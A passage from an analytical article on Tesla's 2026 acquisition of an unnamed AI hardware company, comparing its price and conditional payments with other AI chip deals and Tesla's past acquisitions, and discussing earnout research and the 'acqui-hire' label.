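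When Tesla signed the agreements, analysts were forecasting free cash flow of −$9.78 billion, presumably for the whole of 2026. That now looks far too pessimistic. Free cash flow was about $1.9 billion for the first nine months, so it would have to be about −$11.7 billion in the fourth quarter to match the forecast. With spending of $7 billion, a figure of −$2 billion to −$3 billion is more likely.

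*Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that the merger talks had ended. This probably makes Tesla's 2027 spending easier to pay for. Monteiro said in October that SpaceX was preparing to invest up to $40 billion in a single quarter. Spending at that pace would have used up all of Tesla's cash in little more than three months, although a combined company would also have had access to SpaceX's money.

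## How does the deal compare with other purchases of AI chip companies?

The price of $1.95 billion is ordinary for an AI hardware deal in 2025 or 2026, but the terms are unusual. Tesla made 89% of the price conditional, compared with 41% in the closest comparable deal with published terms. Tesla also published the price but not the target's name, while AMD and Meta named the chip startups they bought but didn't publish the prices.

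The table compares the deal with five others. One of the targets, io, designs consumer devices rather than chips, but OpenAI paid for it entirely in stock, as Tesla did for its target.

| Buyer and target | Price | Paid in | What the buyer got | Disclosed conditions on payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla and an unnamed company, April 2026 | $1.95 billion | Stock and equity awards | A company, its patent and staff | $1.73 billion depends on service, deployment or both |
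| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion in Nvidia's accounts, $20 billion in press reports | Cash | A license and key staff | None on the $17 billion |
| Marvell and Celestial AI, December 2025 | $3.25 billion, rising to as much as $5.5 billion | $1.0 billion in cash, the rest in stock | The whole company | Up to $2.25 billion depends on revenue |
| OpenAI and io, May 2025 | About $6.5 billion | Stock | The whole company, with about 55 staff | None |
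| AMD and Taalas, August 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The whole company | Undisclosed |
| Meta and Rivos, autumn 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The whole company | Undisclosed |

The price OpenAI paid for io included the 23% it already owned, so it issued only about $5 billion of new shares. Shortly before the Meta deal, Rivos had been trying to raise money at a valuation of about $2 billion, which is the best public indication of what Meta paid.

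### Nvidia and Groq: paying for people without buying the company

Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs inference chips, and hired many of its key employees, including the chief executive and the president, according to *Letter from Senators Warren, Blumenthal to NVIDIA on Groq Deal* (Warren and Blumenthal, 2026). The senators wrote that the deal appeared to be structured to avoid antitrust review. Groq kept its cloud business and stayed independent, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025). Groq's last valuation had been close to $7 billion.

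Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives lower figures than the $20 billion reported in the press. Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion, due within a year. By 26 July, it had $986 million left to pay (Nvidia, 2026). The company hasn't explained the $3 billion gap between this $17 billion total and the press figure. Stock awards for the engineers who moved could account for it, since those would count as pay.

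Nvidia bought no shares in Groq, yet it recorded $14.4 billion of goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology. Tesla bought a whole company but reported only a patent and related technology. Most of the difference probably comes from the conditions on payment. Nvidia disclosed no requirement that anyone stay to collect the $17 billion, so the money counted as part of the purchase price, unlike most or all of Tesla's $1.73 billion.

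Neither company was paying mainly for a finished design. Nvidia assigned 15% of its total to existing technology, and Tesla assigned 11%. The similarity is partly luck, because Nvidia estimated what it would cost to recreate Groq's technology, whereas Tesla's $222 million mostly reflects how much it agreed to pay unconditionally.

Nvidia unveiled a processor based on Groq's technology in March, less than three months after the two companies' deal, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Tesla still judged deployment "improbable" about three months after signing its own agreement.

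### Marvell and Celestial AI: a forecast short of the milestone

Marvell's purchase of Celestial AI appears to be the closest match to Tesla's deal. Celestial AI makes optical connections between AI chips, according to Fibre Systems' *Marvell breaks AI limits with Celestial AI Photonic Fabric technology deal*, and links of that general kind would best fit Tesla's needs. Marvell also paid mostly in stock and made part of the price conditional on success.

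Pulse 2.0's *Marvell To Acquire Celestial AI In $3.25 Billion Deal* reported that Celestial AI's shareholders can earn up to 27.2 million more Marvell shares if the business reaches revenue targets. They get some of the shares if cumulative revenue reaches $500 million by the end of Marvell's fiscal year 2029, and all of them if it exceeds $2.0 billion. Unlike Tesla's service conditions, these targets don't require anyone to stay at the company, so outside investors can receive the shares too.

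Marvell's forecast falls well short of the higher target. When it announced that the purchase had closed, Marvell said it expected Celestial AI's sales to reach an annual rate of $500 million in the last quarter of fiscal 2028, then double to $1 billion a year later. If sales grow steadily in between, they will total roughly $1 billion by the deadline, about half of what the full payout requires. Companies tend to forecast cautiously, but Marvell was evidently willing to offer a payment for full success without expecting it. This makes Tesla's use of the word "improbable" seem less strange. A buyer can set a milestone that it doesn't expect the sellers to reach, because the milestone costs it little if they fail.

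The unconditional amounts differ much more than the headline prices. Marvell committed $3.25 billion for Celestial AI, nearly 15 times Tesla's $222 million. Tesla's target either was at a much earlier stage than Celestial AI or had owners with much less bargaining power.

### AMD and Taalas: a name without a price

Taalas builds chips that each run a single AI model, with the model's parameters fixed in the transistors. AMD named the company, described its technology and quoted its chief executive on the day it announced the purchase, but gave no price. BetaKit's *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* (2026) added that the deal still needed regulatory approval.

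AMD's shareholders can therefore judge the technology but can't tell whether AMD overpaid, while Tesla's know the most Tesla could pay but not what it is buying. AMD's disclosure seems more useful to an investor when the purchase is small compared with the buyer, because the price then matters less than what the technology might do.

Taalas also gives some idea of what Tesla might have bought. It was founded in 2023, and its first test chip used TSMC's 6-nanometer process, which is well behind the newest. SiliconANGLE reported that the chip ran a small Meta language model at close to 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. So a young startup can have a working AI processor before anyone has deployed it widely. This weakly supports the idea that Tesla's target had a processor, which had seemed doubtful because designing one on a leading process is expensive.

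### Were Tesla's earlier purchases "far smaller"?

Tesla bought the solar panel company SolarCity in 2016 for about $2.1 billion, according to VectorShift's *Deal Timeline*. That is slightly more than the most Tesla could have paid for the AI hardware company, so Electrek was wrong about SolarCity when it wrote in April that Tesla's previous acquisitions "have been far smaller".

| Purchase | Price | Paid in | Conditional part |
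|---|---|---|---|
| SolarCity, 2016 | About $2.1 billion | Stock | None disclosed |
| Grohmann, 2017 | $135 million | Cash | $25.8 million (19%) |
| Maxwell, 2019 | $207 million | Stock | None disclosed |
| Several others, 2019 | $96 million in total | $80 million in cash | Undisclosed |
| Wiferion, 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| The acquired company, 2026 | $1.95 billion | Stock and equity awards | $1.73 billion (89%) |

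Electrek is right about the rest. The next largest purchase with a known price is Maxwell, a maker of energy storage products, which cost about a ninth as much as the AI hardware company.

The same article also wrongly says that the $96 million included Grohmann and parts of Maxwell. Tesla (2019) listed Maxwell separately in its annual report, at $207 million, and the $96 million covered "various other acquisitions" that year. Grohmann, a German maker of factory automation, had already joined Tesla in January 2017. Electrek's *Tesla confirms several acquisitions worth $96 million* (2019) correctly left Maxwell out of the total and linked the money to two other companies, Hibar and DeepScale.

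Dollar prices are a poor way to compare these deals because Tesla's shares have risen so much. Tesla issued about 11 million shares, or roughly 7% of the company, for SolarCity. Tesla's two stock splits have since turned each of those shares into 15, so they equal about 167 million of today's shares. Tesla issued 902,968 shares for Maxwell, equal to about 13.5 million today. That is two and a half times the roughly 5.4 million shares that a full payout in the 2026 deal would take.

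If the recipients meet none of the conditions, Tesla will have paid $222 million, close to the dollar price of Maxwell. So the deal could be one of Tesla's two largest acquisitions or a mid-sized one.

Tesla's 2019 filings also didn't name the companies it had bought for a total of $96 million. In one filing, Tesla disclosed only that it had issued 67,526 shares to 13 former shareholders of "an acquired subsidiary". Tesla seems to have a habit of withholding the names of small targets, but the 2026 purchase was far larger.

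Grohmann is the only earlier purchase in the table with a disclosed conditional payment. On top of $109.5 million in cash, Tesla set up incentive pay of up to $25.8 million over 36 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla breaks down its $135 million acquisition of Grohmann Engineering* (2017). Tesla then paid the full incentive amount within three months, and Electrek could find no reason for it. The founder, Klaus Grohmann, left Tesla at around that time, which may be connected. Tesla could also release money early or soften a condition for the AI hardware team, so a missed milestone wouldn't necessarily mean that the engineers go unpaid.

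### How often do sellers collect conditional payments?

Researchers have mostly studied earnouts, which are payments to a company's sellers that depend on its results after the sale, and the academic evidence is fairly old. *Earnouts in Mergers* (Kohers and Ang, 2000) examined 938 deals with earnouts from 1984 to 1996, when about one acquisition in 20 had one. Where the payments could be traced, sellers had received roughly 60% of the maximum. *Earnouts* (Cain, Denis and Denis, 2011) studied 990 deals from 1994 to 2003 and found that the earnout averaged about a third of the potential price.

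Recent figures on how much sellers collect from earnouts come mainly from advisers such as SRS Acquiom, which handles payments to shareholders after private companies are sold. It found that sellers collected about 21 cents of each dollar they could have earned, though its clients are not a random sample of all sellers. Excluding life sciences, 33% of its deals in 2023 and 22% in 2024 included earnouts. Earnouts are probably more common in its deals than in the academic samples because the data cover only private companies, whose value is harder to judge.

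At these rates, the recipients in Tesla's deal would get about $1.26 billion in total if they earned 60% of the conditional portion, or about $0.59 billion if they earned 21%.

Neither number deserves much weight, partly because the range is wide but mainly because earnout studies cover money that buyers owe to sellers as part of the price. Most of Tesla's conditional portion is staff pay, and awards that depend only on service probably pay out far more often than earnouts. There is much less public research on such awards, and most of it comes from pay consultants' surveys of their own clients.

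Most earnouts depend on revenue or profit, which customers and competitors affect. Tesla's milestones depend instead on deployment, which Tesla largely controls, so the engineers could miss one because Tesla chose a different chip. Purchases of drug startups are a somewhat closer match, because buyers often tie a large part of the price to clinical trials or approval.

The 89% share is well over twice the average that Cain and colleagues found, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because their figure leaves out pay for staff who stay. If Tesla had bought the company for $222 million and separately announced $1.73 billion of stock awards for its new employees, a study of earnouts might have recorded no conditional price.

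### Is "acqui-hire" the right label?

Electrek's label fits the way Tesla is paying, but it is misleading about what Tesla bought.

*Acqui-hiring* (Coyle and Polsky, 2013) describes how Silicon Valley companies typically arrange these deals. The buyer divides its money into one pool for the startup's investors and another for the engineers, who have to stay to collect theirs. The buyer usually drops the startup's product and gives the engineers other work. Tesla's split between $222 million and $1.73 billion looks a lot like those two pools.

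Buyers have good reason to insist on the second pool. *Predictable Exodus* (Kim, 2018) compared people who joined a company because it had bought their startup with regular hires at the same kinds of companies. About a third of the people who came through a purchase left within a year, compared with 12% of the regular hires. Engineers who never chose to work for Tesla might well leave without a large reward for staying.

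Tesla doesn't seem to have dropped the company's product. It bought a patent and technology that it called "developed", and tied some of the awards to deploying that technology. If Tesla had only wanted engineers for AI6 or Dojo 3, it would have done better to promise them shares for staying four years, since awards tied to deployment pay nothing for excellent work on a different chip.

Other deals more closely fit the description of buying a company for its team. In 2025 AMD took on the team behind Untether AI, another Toronto chip startup, and BetaKit described that as a deal for the team. Tesla's purchase of Wiferion, a wireless charging startup, may have ended up as the same kind of deal. LJ Device's *Tesla acquires AI hardware company amid AI, robotics efforts* (2026), a repost of an Austin American-Statesman article, says that Tesla bought Wiferion in 2023 and later sold it. Press reports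 at the time said that Tesla kept some of the engineers.

Tesla hasn't disclosed how much of the money depends on deployment, which is the strongest reason for doubt. If most of it requires only continued employment, Tesla was mostly buying a team, and "acqui-hire" would be fair. If nearly all of it requires deployment, the engineers are closer to contractors with one very large bonus for finishing the job. The July filing slightly supports the second reading, because Tesla attributed the missing expense to performance conditions and didn't mention any awards for service alone.

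On the current evidence, Tesla bought an unfinished technology and reserved most of the money for the people who can finish it.
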